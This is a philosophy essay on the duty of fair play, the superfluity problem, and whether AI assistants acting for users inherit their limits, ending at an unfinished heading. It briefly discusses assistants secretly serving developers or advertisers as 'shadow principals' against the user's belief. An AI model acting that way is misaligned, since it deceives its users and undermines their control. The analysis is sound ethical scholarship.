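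This is also a difficulty for people who don't judge acts by their results. A generous person doesn't make useless gifts. Kant's ban on refusing to help people in need applies to the pint only if the pint would help. Nefsky suspects that the objection also threatens accounts on which it is wrong to make an exception of oneself, which would include Salomon's.

She also objects that fairness requires nothing until some people have begun to contribute, so it can't explain why anyone should start. The objection is fair if fairness is offered as a complete solution to her problem, but it doesn't count against the duty of fair play, which was never meant to bind the first person who holds back.

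### Contributions that people can see

Cullity anticipated something like the superfluity problem in 2000. He answered in part that a pint is a perceptible contribution, even though it has no perceptible effect on what the group achieves. Nefsky replies that this is irrelevant, since what matters is whether the pint does anything towards relieving the men's thirst. She seems right, because Small's pushing is also perceptible to anyone who watches him.

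In 2020, Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren proposed a related answer. They distinguish the outcome that matters, such as the men's suffering, from the underlying quantity it depends on, here the water in the cart. They argue that anyone who adds to that quantity takes part in what the group achieves, which is a reason to add to it even if the addition doesn't change the outcome.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, tests this with a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Two starving hikers have no money. One passer-by has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill, and a third has a quarter. The two bills buy three bars with or without the quarter. The quarter would add to the money in the machine, but it is hard to believe that the person holding it has any moral reason to put it in.

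Even if there were such a reason, it would not be a reason to give a whole pint. Someone who added a single drop and drank the rest would also have added to the water in the cart, but if all ten thousand people did that, the men would still be thirsty. Nefsky calls this the disconnect problem, because the proposed reason is not connected to the kind of act that would relieve the suffering if enough people did it.

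### Thousands of Smalls

A better reply starts from a difference between the car example and Drops of Water. In the car example, Small is the only person too weak to do useful work. Suppose instead that thousands of people like him could get the car up the hill if most of them pushed, though no single push would make any difference. It then seems natural to say that each does a fair share by pushing. Nefsky agrees in a footnote, and accepts that each has a reason to push. But she thinks the symmetry between them only points towards an explanation, which must show that no single push is really superfluous.

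Defenders of fairness can offer a different explanation. Pushes as weak as Small's are now the ones that move the car. Someone has to supply them, and he has no better claim than anyone else to be excused. His own push makes no difference in either version, so its effect can't decide whether it is a share of the work.

Cullity's later work fits this explanation better than his remark about perceptible pints did. He asks whether the group still does something worthwhile when it includes the extra members. It doesn't once the tank is full, but a protest of 100,000 people might be twice as effective as one of 50,000. No individual protester makes a significant difference, but that doesn't excuse the next person from joining, since it is equally true of everyone who already has.

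A surplus contribution is also, in one sense, still a cause. In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz (2023) imagines ten thousand strangers who each throw a rock at a man, though ten rocks would be enough to kill him. No single rock was necessary, yet Katz is reluctant to say that none of the throwers caused the death. One test counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of acts that was sufficient for the result. By that test, all 950 households help cause the good pressure, because each belongs to many possible groups of exactly 500. Katz admits that each contribution is very small when so many others contribute, and that calling it a cause doesn't settle how much it matters morally.

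### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution is to deny that an act must be able to make a difference to be useful. She set it out in a 2017 article, "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference", and summarised it in a 2016 post on the blog *Featured Philosop-her*. She writes in the post that some causal contributions make progress towards the outcome, but others are superfluous and don't help.

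Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, explains how she tells them apart. Suppose an act could be part of what causes an outcome. It could help if three things are true when the person acts:

- The outcome may come about.
- The outcome may fail to come about.
- If it fails, this may be at least partly because too few people acted in that way.

Nefsky's example of a superfluous act is a driver who has already paid for parking until six o'clock, when parking becomes free, but puts more money in the meter. The driver gets no ticket partly because the meter shows time remaining, so the extra money is one of the causes. But it didn't help, because there was never any chance of a ticket for lack of money. A pint poured into the cart, by contrast, could help as long as it is still possible that the men will get enough water and also possible that they will go thirsty because too few people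 gave.

Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Touborg defend a related idea in *Reasons for action* (2022), which bases reasons on how much an act changes the security of an outcome. In the town, one could measure security by how many more households would have to start watering before the pressure failed. With 50 sprinklers on, that number is 451, and turning one off raises it to 452.

Barrett and Raskoff object that Nefsky uses "helping" as a technical term. Everyone agrees that there is a reason to help in the ordinary sense, which involves making a difference, but it doesn't follow that there is a reason to help in Nefsky's sense, which doesn't require making one. They think the wrongness of free riding explains why there is such a reason, and they support this with a story about factory farmers. Supply chains become so exact that each purchase affects how many animals suffer, and conscientious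 people stop buying meat. The farmers then restore enough slack that no single purchase matters, although large groups of customers have as much effect as before. If the duty depended on the effect of one person's purchase, everyone could now go back to eating meat. Barrett and Raskoff don't believe that adding slack could remove the duty.

The story is persuasive about slack that a group of customers can overcome, but less informative about the 450 households in the town whose restraint isn't needed to maintain the pressure.

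Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's account gives odd results when the other contributors aren't people. Suppose 9,999 machines, instead of people, might each release a pint into the cart. If only acts count, her account implies that there is no reason to add a pint, because machines don't act. Now suppose 9,999 selfish people intend to keep their water but might slip on a wet floor and spill it into the cart. Her account implies that there is a reason in this case, because these people do act, if only by accident. Fanciullo finds the two cases much alike. He suggests that if it matters who the other contributors are, what matters is whether they intend to contribute.

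We would expect that if fairness were part of the reason. Nobody treats a machine unfairly by failing to match its pint, or owes anything to a man who slipped. But fairness can't be the only reason. In another of Fanciullo's cases, everyone else on earth is in the desert and will die without enough water, and only the machines can supply the rest of the water. Many people would still pour in their pint, but not out of fairness to the machines.

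### Aid and mutual benefit

The superfluity problem is most serious for aid. The point of giving the pint is to relieve the men's thirst, so if it can't help, the fact that others have given theirs is a poor reason to waste it. The person should find something useful to do, as Small should. The same goes for some contributions to schemes of mutual benefit. A conscript as weak as Small would be no use in the trenches, and his fellow citizens could fairly ask him to contribute something else.

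Restraint faces the same problem even if it wastes no effort, because a dry lawn is still a real loss. Nefsky's point about pouring water on the ground has a counterpart here. A torturer who turned the dial and then burned the fifty dollars would be no richer than those who refused, and would have done nothing for the victim. Similarly, a household that ran its hose into the street drain all evening would have a lawn as dry as its neighbours', but would not have done its part.

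The duty of fair play avoids Nefsky's objection because it is owed to the people who are holding back. Nefsky can dismiss equality among the pint-holders as a change of topic because the topic was the thirsty men. The town has no such third party, since the neighbours both produce the benefit and enjoy it. They complain that the 50 households use a freedom that everyone else has given up for that benefit. The complaint also applies to the household with its hose in the drain, even though that household gains little from its privilege.

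The problem does affect how much the duty requires. For good water pressure, 500 households must skip watering their lawns each evening. Any household could be one of the 500, whereas Small could never be one of the six people who push the car. If households took turns, each would skip every other evening. A household that waters every night therefore does none of its share, while one that has skipped every night has done twice its share and can reasonably say that half its sacrifice was wasted.

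A harder test is an evening when the outcome is already certain, which Nefsky calls a closed case. In her example, Bill Gates has set up a perfectly reliable machine that will fill the cart whatever anyone gives. She argues that people should have more reason to give a pint when the outcome still depends on what they do, and that theories which ignore usefulness can't explain this. Fair play can explain part of it. If the water company installed a pump that guaranteed good pressure, holding back would achieve nothing, so nobody would owe it to anyone.

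But suppose 950 households have set timers that lock their garden taps from six o'clock until morning. At seven the pressure is safe whatever the other 50 do, so by Nefsky's conditions those 50 can't help by holding back. They are still enjoying the safe pressure that their neighbours' restraint has secured, and the complaint against them seems as strong as on any other evening. If so, the duty of fair play can't depend on helping, even in her broad sense.

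This doesn't contradict Nefsky, who says only that an account of how people can avoid collective harm must show that their acts are useful. Fairness and other considerations can then add to that account. She treats separately the question of why someone should stay out of a harm that is already inevitable. She thinks the last of the thousand torturers has at least some reason to leave the dial alone, even if the victim's full suffering is by then inevitable.

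## When an AI assistant acts for a user, who owes the duty?

Maya lives in the town and has asked an AI assistant to keep her grass green. It runs her sprinkler for half an hour at seven every evening, so hers is one of the 50 sprinklers that run while 950 households hold back. But Maya hasn't turned the sprinkler on herself since spring, the assistant doesn't use water for itself, and the company that developed it is in another country and its staff have never heard of the town. The 950 households have the same complaint as before, but it is harder to tell whom it is against.

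*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) discusses assistants like Maya's, which plan and carry out series of actions for a user. Few writers have asked how the duty of fair play applies to such a system. The closest work is about human representatives, such as managers and lawyers, and about the legal duties of AI systems, so applying it to Maya's lawn takes some extra steps.

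People owe the duty of fair play if they benefit from a scheme and have a part to play in it. Rawls and Simmons add that people must have accepted the benefit.

| | Benefits from the pressure? | Accepts the benefit? | Has a part to play? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maya | Yes, she has good showers | Yes, if she knows about the ban and thinks the pressure is worth it | Yes, the ban covers her household |
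| The assistant | Apparently not | Doubtful | It controls the tap, but has no share of its own |
| The developer | Not directly, though greener lawns may help it sell the assistant | Not while it is unaware of the scheme | None under the ban, but it sets the defaults for every copy |

Maya fits best. Delegating the watering changes neither her showers nor the ban on her household.

### The limit an assistant inherits

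If Maya isn't allowed to water in the evening, paying a gardener to do it for her doesn't make it acceptable. The business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster called this the Nemo Dat Principle, after the Latin maxim that nobody can give what they don't have. *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures* (von Kriegstein, 2016) uses it to explain why company managers have some of their duties to the public.

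Von Kriegstein amends Joseph Heath's view that companies may compete for profit because competitive markets are efficient. On Heath's view, companies therefore shouldn't profit in ways that undermine this efficiency, such as polluting or misleading customers, and this restraint is part of a manager's professional ethics. Von Kriegstein replies that a manager's job is to help one company succeed, not to look after the market, just as players in a football tournament should try to win even if it was organised to entertain a crowd. He concludes that the restraint applies first to the shareholders, whose interests the company pursues, and that managers inherit it by acting for them.

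On Heath's version, a manager who pollutes could say in their defence that they put loyalty to the shareholders above a duty to the public. On von Kriegstein's version, loyalty can't conflict with that duty, because loyalty extends only to the shareholders' legitimate interests. By the same reasoning, an assistant that leaves Maya's sprinkler off isn't being disloyal to her, because she couldn't have given it permission to turn the sprinkler on.

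One exception is that a person who may not handle toxic chemicals can hire an expert to do it, because the expert's skill protects everyone else. This exception covers acts that are wrong because they are dangerous in unskilled hands. Maya's watering was not wrong for that reason, so even if her assistant could read a meter and water only when there was room for another sprinkler, that wouldn't entitle her to one of the spare places.

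*Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum, 2000) uses the name "the problem of hired hands" for the question of how anyone could have an obligation to do for a client what would be wrong to do for themselves.

Applbaum compares two imaginary societies. In Badland, everyone pursues their own advantage by any means that nobody penalises. One person dumps toxic waste near a neighbour's garden, and another refuses to repay a loan. In Roland, the same harms occur, but each person appoints a trustee and also serves as a trustee for someone else. The trustees lobby for the dumping and avoid repaying the loan on their clients' behalf, and the people of Roland are proud of their professional virtue. Applbaum thinks the trustees' promises to serve their clients don't excuse them, because a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force.

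A town full of assistants could come to resemble Roland. No household would decide to water in the evening. Each would only have asked for a green lawn, and each assistant would be serving its user. In one respect the town would be worse off than Roland, where every harmful act has a human trustee behind it who could have refused. Applbaum describes an excuse, the "no-hands" solution, on which the professional role, not the person in it, performs the nasty act. When an assistant runs the sprinkler, there may be no person in the role.

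Lawyers claim permission to be more partisan than other people, and an assistant's defender might claim the same for it. The usual justification is that partisans on opposing sides produce a good result between them. Some people argue more cautiously that if some lawyers are going to be partisan, it is best that all of them are. Neither argument works for the town, because no assistant represents the shared interest in keeping up the water pressure, and if 50 households have partisan assistants, it isn't best for the other 950 to have them too.

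Applbaum thinks fair play itself is the most promising defence of some sharp practices. Roughly, people who willingly benefit from a competitive game may have to put up with tactics that its rules allow. Here the principle creates a permission instead of a duty. But the 950 aren't competing with Maya for water. Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, distinguishes market transactions, which follow the logic of competition, from transactions within an organisation, where cooperative norms apply. Maya's assistant can haggle hard over the price of a new hose, but when it turns the hose on, it is dealing with people who are cooperating.

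The law about human agents supports the same conclusion when a scheme has legal force. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe et al. (2025) explain that an agent must generally obey the principal, the person the agent acts for, but only if the instructions are lawful. An agent has no authority to do what the principal could not do directly, and an agent who breaks the law under orders is still liable. They use these rules as a guide to how AI should behave, but don't argue that agency law as a whole should apply to it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents under the common law.

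Agency law covers less than Goodpaster's principle does. If the ban is only a town meeting resolution, an instruction to water is lawful, and the law gives a gardener no reason to refuse it. But Maya still owes it to her neighbours not to water, so she has no permission to pass on to the gardener.

### When the user has an excuse, or has never heard of the scheme

An assistant that inherits its user's limits should also inherit the user's exemptions. If the family with new turf may water, it would be strange if its assistant could not. Von Kriegstein considers the reverse of the Nemo Dat Principle, that people may not hire someone to do what they may do themselves, and finds it implausible in most cases. Some permissions are personal, though, such as telling one's wife that one no longer loves her, and in other cases bringing in an agent would make a permissible harm impermissible.

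The worry about turning a small harm into a large one could apply to assistants. A family that waters by hand will probably stop when the turf looks wet. An assistant might run six sprinklers until ten o'clock every night for a month, because nobody told it to stop and it doesn't get tired. The exemption was only for saving the turf, and the same limit applies when an assistant does the watering.

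The case is harder when the user doesn't know about the restriction. Suppose Maya moved in last month and has never heard of the ban, but the assistant retrieved the council's rules when it set up the irrigation. On Simmons's view, she owes nothing until she knows about the ban, so the assistant has no limit to inherit. On Arneson's and Cullity's views, she can already owe her part, though she isn't to blame for failing to do it. The assistant then inherits the limit, and because it has the rules on file, her ignorance doesn't excuse it if it breaks the ban.

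O'Keefe et al. suggest that the law might treat an AI system as knowing anything that someone entered into it during use, and perhaps anything that its training data repeated often. They compare this with a rule that a corporation has notice of whatever is in its own records. One could extend the idea to the system's user, so that Maya would have notice of whatever her assistant had on file. That might be a reasonable rule for issuing fines, but it wouldn't satisfy Simmons, because Maya herself still wouldn't know. The law isn't settled either. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that some scholars want to modify agency law partly because it is hard to determine what an AI agent knows and ought to know.

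If Maya told the assistant never to bother her with local rules, she would be like the family that throws away the council's letters unopened. But most people have a more innocent reason for using an assistant. They want to stop thinking about the garden, and as a result they also stop hearing about the schemes it belongs to.

### Could the assistant owe it in its own right?

If the assistant itself owed the duty, the duty would remain even when the user was ignorant. But the assistant could owe it only if it were capable of having obligations and benefited from the scheme.

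O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law currently imposes duties only on persons, so an AI system told to follow the law has no legal duties to obey. One remedy is to treat a system as breaking the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe prefers to give AI agents actual legal duties. He expects them to do things no human could, such as talking to hundreds of people at once or erasing their own memory, and a court would struggle to imagine a human doing the same.

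O'Keefe et al. call an entity with such duties a "legal actor". The law must be able to attribute actions to a legal actor and must impose duties on it, but the actor needs no rights. The law already separates rights and duties in the opposite way for young children, who have many rights and few duties. O'Keefe et al. also answer the objection that an AI system is only a tool. They say that nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, but that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

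Many legal duties also involve a mental state, such as intent. O'Keefe et al. argue that courts could infer a working equivalent from the system's instructions, its training, its written reasoning, or research into its internal processes. If that failed, the law could consider only what the system did. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) likewise observes that an AI agent's behaviour will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever the agent's legal status.

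These arguments make legal duties for assistants look workable, but fair play is a moral duty. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) distinguishes legal personhood, a status that a legal system can confer on almost anything, from moral agency, which concerns the motivations behind an entity's actions, and no legislature can supply those motivations.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models lack commitments. On this view, responsible agents commit themselves to what they do and stand behind it, while a language model maps inputs to probable outputs, and sampling randomly from those outputs is not choosing. A functionalist, who thinks that having a mental state is a matter of how a system works, could answer that describing a system as an input-output mapping doesn't show that it has no commitments, since someone might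 one day describe a brain that way. Keshet considers functionalism and rejects it, so the disagreement depends on a much older one about minds.

Even writers who judge these systems by their behaviour tend not to call them moral agents. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes testing whether a model's outputs stay within the range of ethically defensible human responses, but maintains that the model only simulates moral behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. In his account of fair play, Rawls expected people who reject a practice to say so before their turn to comply. It is hard to hold an assistant to that if it would endorse the practice in one conversation and reject it in the next.

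Even if all these doubts are mistaken and assistants can have moral obligations, the duty of fair play is a return for something received, so an assistant can owe it only if it has benefited. Proposals for legal duties avoid this problem, since the law can forbid theft even to someone who gains nothing from other people's honesty. Good water pressure makes the assistant's task easier, but Maya gets the shower and the lawn. Gabriel and colleagues assume that the assistants they discuss have no moral standing, so that it doesn't matter morally, for the assistant's own sake, whether it achieves its goals. If they are right, an assistant can't benefit in the sense that fair play requires. Otherwise, we would need to know what is good for an assistant before deciding whether this scheme provides it.

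This matters little, as the case of a human gardener who commutes from the next town shows. He can have obligations, but he showers at home and gets nothing from the ban except perhaps some business. Like Sam, Simmons's salesman, he owes the residents nothing under their scheme. Yet he shouldn't water Maya's lawn at seven, because she isn't allowed to ask him to. If the limit he inherits from her is enough to explain why he would be wrong to water it, an assistant doesn't need a duty of its own either.

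Someone might reply that conduct can be unfair without benefiting the person responsible. Newey's teacher, who grades essays by rolling a die, is unfair but gains nothing. On Cullity's account, the wrong in free riding is preferential treatment, and an assistant could give that to Maya as easily as to itself. The reply has some force, but a teacher's role is to be impartial among students, while an assistant's role is to favour its user. That favouritism is limited here because Maya has no right to this particular favour, so the limit still depends on her duty.

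The inherited limit does end when the assistant has no user to inherit it from. If Maya emigrated and left the assistant running, the sprinkler might go on for months outside an empty house. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests, by analogy with maritime law, that a form of legal personhood could fill the accountability gap that ownerless systems leave. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would instead attach every obligation to an existing legal person and let an abandoned agent's credentials expire, after which other systems would refuse to deal with it. Letting the credentials expire seems simpler for Maya's sprinkler, because nobody in the empty house benefits from the water pressure and the neighbours need the water turned off rather than someone who owes them restraint.

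### What the developer gains and controls

Gabriel and colleagues argued in 2024 that a well-aligned assistant has to respond to the claims of four parties: the assistant itself, the user, the developer and society. They consider it misaligned if it disproportionately favours one at another's expense, for example the user over society, the developer over the user, or society over the user. They say an assistant should be "loyal but not too loyal", and warn that non-users are especially likely to lose out when the harm to them is spread thinly.

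Maya's lawn fits this scheme awkwardly because the showers are fine, so there is no thinly spread harm. Gabriel and colleagues mention a popular proposal, based on Mill's harm principle, to let people use AI however they like as long as they don't harm others. On an ordinary evening, that would let Maya water. But they also count an assistant as misaligned if it is unfair, even when the unfairness benefits nobody. They judge what is disproportionate by principles that a society reaches through a fair process and endorses, and a town meeting's ban on evening watering looks like a small example. Their account would then count against the assistant's watering, though it leaves open which of the four parties owes restraint to the 950.

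Later work makes the developer look less neutral. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that developers, platforms and advertisers can act as "shadow principals": the assistant serves their aims while the user believes it works only for the user. Users of closed commercial models usually can't change much about how the system works. Suppose a seed company pays the developer to have assistants recommend a grass that needs a lot of water, and water it at seven. Maya never chose that, and the less control she has, the less sense it makes to put the whole duty on her. The seed company has no claim on the town's water, so it can't authorise the watering either.

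The developer doesn't owe fair play merely because it makes money from Maya and evening watering may be part of why she likes the product. If profiting indirectly were enough, the relatives in Simmons's example would owe something for their presents. The developer is more involved than the relatives, though. It resembles a company that sells a gadget for opening ticket barriers. The company never rides the train, but it makes its living by helping other people ride free. It does wrong by helping them breach their duty, rather than by breaching a duty of its own.

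The developer's choices also work on a larger scale than any one household's. Suppose 300 of the households that have been holding back start using the assistant, which waters at seven by default. With the original 50, that makes 350 sprinklers. The pressure holds, and the 300 now get 11 each while the remaining 650 still get 10. Now suppose 600 of them use it. At least 600 sprinklers come on, the pressure fails, and everyone who had 10 ends up with 1 or 0. The developer caused this with one setting, which no household could have done alone. In this case, the ordinary duty not to harm people is enough to explain the 950's complaint against the developer, without the duty of fair play.

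Below that scale, dividing responsibility among three parties can leave nobody responsible. Suppose that accepting a benefit requires knowledge, and Maya has never heard of the ban. Then she owes nothing, the assistant owes nothing because it doesn't benefit, and the developer owes nothing because it isn't a member of the scheme and there is no breach for it to assist. A few hundred households could free ride this way without anyone breaching a duty. O'Keefe et al. similarly worry that people could create a class of powerful actors without any legal duties.

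This seems a good reason to reject the strict knowledge requirement, at least for people who delegate. Maya is less of a bystander than the people Simmons wanted to protect, because the assistant she put in charge of her garden can find out about the scheme and act on it. Rejecting the requirement also gives the developer something definite to do. The developer can't know about every town's ban, but it knows that towns have such bans, and it can make the assistant check before turning on the water. A blanket rule against evening watering would be simpler, but it would kill the turf of families with a proper exemption, which Gabriel and colleagues would count as favouring society at the user's expense.

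In some schemes the developer is a full member. Suppose several developers agree that each of their assistants will check the water company's small website no more than once an hour, so that the site stays up. If one developer lets its assistants check every minute, it knowingly benefits from the others' restraint without doing its own part. This is an ordinary breach of fair play by the developer, and its users may not know about it.

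### One assistant in many gardens

Maya's neighbour Tom is one of the 950, and he uses the same assistant. One copy keeps his sprinkler off because he asked it to, while another runs Maya's. A law firm would normally refuse to act for both sides of a dispute, so the assistant may seem to have a conflict of interest.

If assistants inherit their users' limits, the conflict mostly disappears. Tom and Maya owe each other the same restraint, so Maya's copy has no permission to water, and neither copy has to act against the other's user. The idea that the assistant owes the duty in its own right handles this case less well. O'Keefe notes that the law may need doctrines for deciding when several copies of a model count as one actor. If all the copies in the town counted as one participant, someone might say it was doing its part overall because it held back in most gardens and watered in only a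 few. Tom wouldn't accept that leaving his lawn dry made up for watering Maya's.

An assistant can be more partisan if the town decides to hand out its 450 spare places. Tom wants one for his vegetables and Maya wants one for her grass. Each copy of the assistant can argue its user's case as well as it honestly can, because someone else will decide between them. Applbaum's opposing advocates make some sense here. But this arrangement requires an impartial judge or a lottery, and there is neither when an assistant just turns on the tap.

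The developer is in the hardest position because both Tom and Maya pay it. Tom's restraint helps make evening watering valuable to Maya, so the developer would be selling her that advantage while charging him for help in keeping his sprinkler off. It could defend a rule that made both copies of the assistant respect the ban, or one that let both apply for an exemption. A rule that let each copy do whatever its own user preferred would be much harder to explain to Tom.

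## Can anyone owe fair play to an AI agent?

Tom's copy of the assistant leaves his sprinkler off every evening, which helps give Maya a good shower. If she waters anyway, she is unfair to Tom. She is unfair to his assistant too, but only if an assistant can be owed fair play.

Hart gave the claim to fair play to those who have submitted to the restrictions. Rawls added that cooperation must require a sacrifice from each participant, or at least limit their liberty. Tosi calls this the costs condition. If the participants give nothing up, the people who benefit have no duty of fairness toward them, though they may be ungrateful.

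### Has the assistant given anything up?

Nobody owes restraint to a timer that locks a garden tap at six o'clock. An AI assistant, however, could open the tap, but it has the watering ban on file and keeps the tap shut because of it. If it cites the ban when it refuses to water, it at least behaves as if the ban were a requirement, as it must under Tosi's account of rules.

But a household without a lawn also keeps to the ban, and it has no claim on anyone because it gives nothing up. In Hart's argument, limits on liberty matter because all people have an equal right to be free. The ban may limit an assistant's liberty even if the assistant sacrifices nothing, since it rules out something the assistant could otherwise do. But unless assistants also have a right to be free, they can have a claim only if restraint is in some way bad for them.

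Whether it is bad for them depends partly on what well-being is, which Tosi leaves open. Some philosophers think people do well when they get what they want. Others think certain things, such as friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. On the first view, an assistant could lose something if its goals count as desires. Tom's copy still loses nothing, because Tom told it to keep the sprinkler off and it succeeds every evening. A copy whose user wants green grass is more likely to lose something, because the developer's general rules frustrate its goal by forbidding it to water at seven.

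### The indirect route: a claim for the user

The simpler answer is that the claim belongs to the person who goes without. Tom would have liked greener grass and gave it up. His claim is the same when an assistant controls the tap as it would be if he had told a gardener not to water. Neither Hart nor Rawls considered such a case, but this extension needs no new principle and doesn't depend on what the assistant is like inside.

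Sometimes developers rather than users bear the burden of an agent's restraint. When several developers agree that their assistants will check the water company's website only once an hour, each accepts a slightly worse product, so the developers have claims against one another. Running more agents doesn't give a user a larger claim. If Tom runs 40 agents that all stay away from the website, he has still given up only one person's use of it.

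The indirect route is less clear when users don't know what their assistants are doing. Suppose Priya's assistant obeys the ban by default, and she blames her brown lawn on the soil. She bears a burden, but she hasn't chosen to contribute to anything, and Cullity counts people as cooperating only if they intend to contribute. If she once told the assistant to follow local rules, that seems to be enough intention, just as people who have tax taken from their wages don't have to think about public services every month to count as contributing. If she gave no such instruction, it is doubtful that she has submitted to anything in Hart's sense, even though her neighbours have good showers partly because her lawn goes unwatered.

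On the indirect route, an agent that acts for nobody has no claim to fair play, and nobody has one on its behalf. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, think it unlikely that people will ever build artificial agents that don't ultimately benefit some human. If they are right, the indirect route covers nearly every case.

### The direct route: a claim for the agent

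An AI agent could itself have a claim to fair play if it had interests and its restraint set them back. Several recent works argue that AI systems have interests or might soon have them. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that major theories of well-being imply that some existing AI systems have well-being, even if they are not conscious. The more cautious *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) treats AI systems with interests of their own as a near-term prospect. It recommends that companies look for evidence of consciousness and robust agency, but it doesn't claim that any system definitely has either.

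*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) suggests that a system might matter morally without being conscious, for example if it had an unconscious physical state similar enough to consciousness. *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* argues that people who exploit a care robot could wrong the robot itself, which is a stronger charge than saying they have a bad attitude towards it.

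*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) makes the argument closest to fair play, because it starts from Rawls. In his later work, Rawls counted people as full members of society if they had the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires feelings, and that an AI system with both would be a person and a "self-authenticating source of valid claims". Those claims could presumably include a claim to other people's fair play.

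Many philosophers reject the idea that something without feelings can have interests. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) assumes that a being matters morally only if it is sentient, or able to have experiences that feel good or bad. On that view, even a conscious being has no real interests if nothing ever feels good or bad to it. Seeing interests where none exist can also be dangerous. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reports Anil Seth's warnings that people who wrongly believe AI systems are conscious might waste resources on the systems' welfare and find the systems harder to control.

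Even if some AI systems have interests, the direct route also requires that the restraint be bad for the agent, and an agent may care about many things without caring whether a sprinkler runs. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* proposes a test that might help: whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. An agent would have a claim to fair play only if leaving the tap shut produced one of the bad states.

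To be owed fair play, an agent also has to last long enough. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that a copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes might be sentient while it runs, but that Rawls's two capacities belong to someone who exercises them over a whole life. Fair play also takes time, because people hold back on some days and benefit on others. If a copy shuts the tap at seven and stops running five minutes later, it is hard to say whom Maya would be repaying by holding back on Thursday.

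Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think any current system is a person, or that future systems will become persons unless someone designs them to. The direct route therefore looks weak at present, though new systems could change that. It would also add little in most cases. If an assistant and its user both had claims against Maya, both claims would require her to leave her sprinkler off. The direct route changes the conclusion only when no person loses out, as with an agent that has outlived its user.

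In those cases it would also raise a new problem, because if every copy had a claim, anyone could create more claims by starting more copies. Copies would soon fill a lottery for the town's 450 spare places. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly expect artificial persons' claims to differ from human ones, partly because artificial persons would differ in their personal identity and in what they need to continue existing.

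### How people treat cooperative machines

People don't usually treat a machine's cooperation as something they must return, at least in the United States. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with 1,975 participants in total. Each person played one game for money, with either an anonymous human or an AI agent. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

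In the study published in 2025, Karpus and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played the same games. The table shows how often people cooperated.

| Game | US, with human | US, with AI | Japan, with human | Japan, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
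| Chicken | 69% | 56% | – | – |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | – | – |
| Reciprocity (final choice) | 43% | 22% | – | – |

Distrust doesn't explain why the Americans cooperated less with AI. In the Trust game, 79 per cent of second players expected cooperation from a human partner and 83 per cent from an AI partner. Nor were the Americans simply trying to beat a machine. In the Stag Hunt, a player who expects cooperation can finish ahead of the other player by defecting, but earns less than by cooperating. The gap in cooperation between human and AI partners in that game was small and not statistically significant. In the Reciprocity game, the second player takes a risk for the first with nothing extra to gain, and the first then decides whether to share the winnings or keep everything. People who kept everything felt less guilty if their partner was an AI.

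Karpus and colleagues offer an untested explanation. People may cooperate with one another because they recognise that both sides are giving something up. If they think a machine only follows its programming, they don't see its cooperation as a sacrifice. This is close to Rawls's condition, although the players may never have thought of it that way.

These results don't show that the Americans breached a duty. In the games that both countries played, the AI cooperated at random, as often as humans had in the same role, and its points benefited no human. So on the indirect route, nobody had a claim against the players who exploited it. In some of the follow-up experiments, participants learned that the AI was earning money for an institution, and they still exploited it in the Trust game. That is more troubling because the institution lost money, but two players who meet once are hardly the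 kind of scheme Hart had in mind.

The Japanese results don't show that people owe machines anything either. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. If guilt decided what people owed, whether an assistant was owed fair play could depend on which country its user lived in. The study also had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap as small as the one it observed between Japanese players' treatment of humans and of AI, so it can't show that they treat the two alike. It does provide good evidence that they exploited the AI less than Americans did in the Trust game.

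People share more with a machine when its earnings go to a human. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023), 1,198 Americans played games in which they chose how to divide money. They shared about 30 per cent of the time with a human partner, and about 24 per cent of the time with a machine whose earnings went to its programmer or to another participant. They shared 13 per cent of the time when the machine kept the money, and 9 per cent when nobody received it.

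This pattern fits the indirect route fairly well. But players who heard nothing about where the money went shared only 14 per cent of the time, and von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people form beliefs about this in a self-serving way. Maya may likewise find it convenient to think of the silent sprinklers as machines that happen to be off rather than as neighbours going without. Incentives can help with such attitudes. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) found that both incentives helped people overcome a bias against partners they assumed to be machines. But a fine that makes Maya hold back doesn't create a duty to her neighbours that she didn't already have.

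### When people don't know who is using AI

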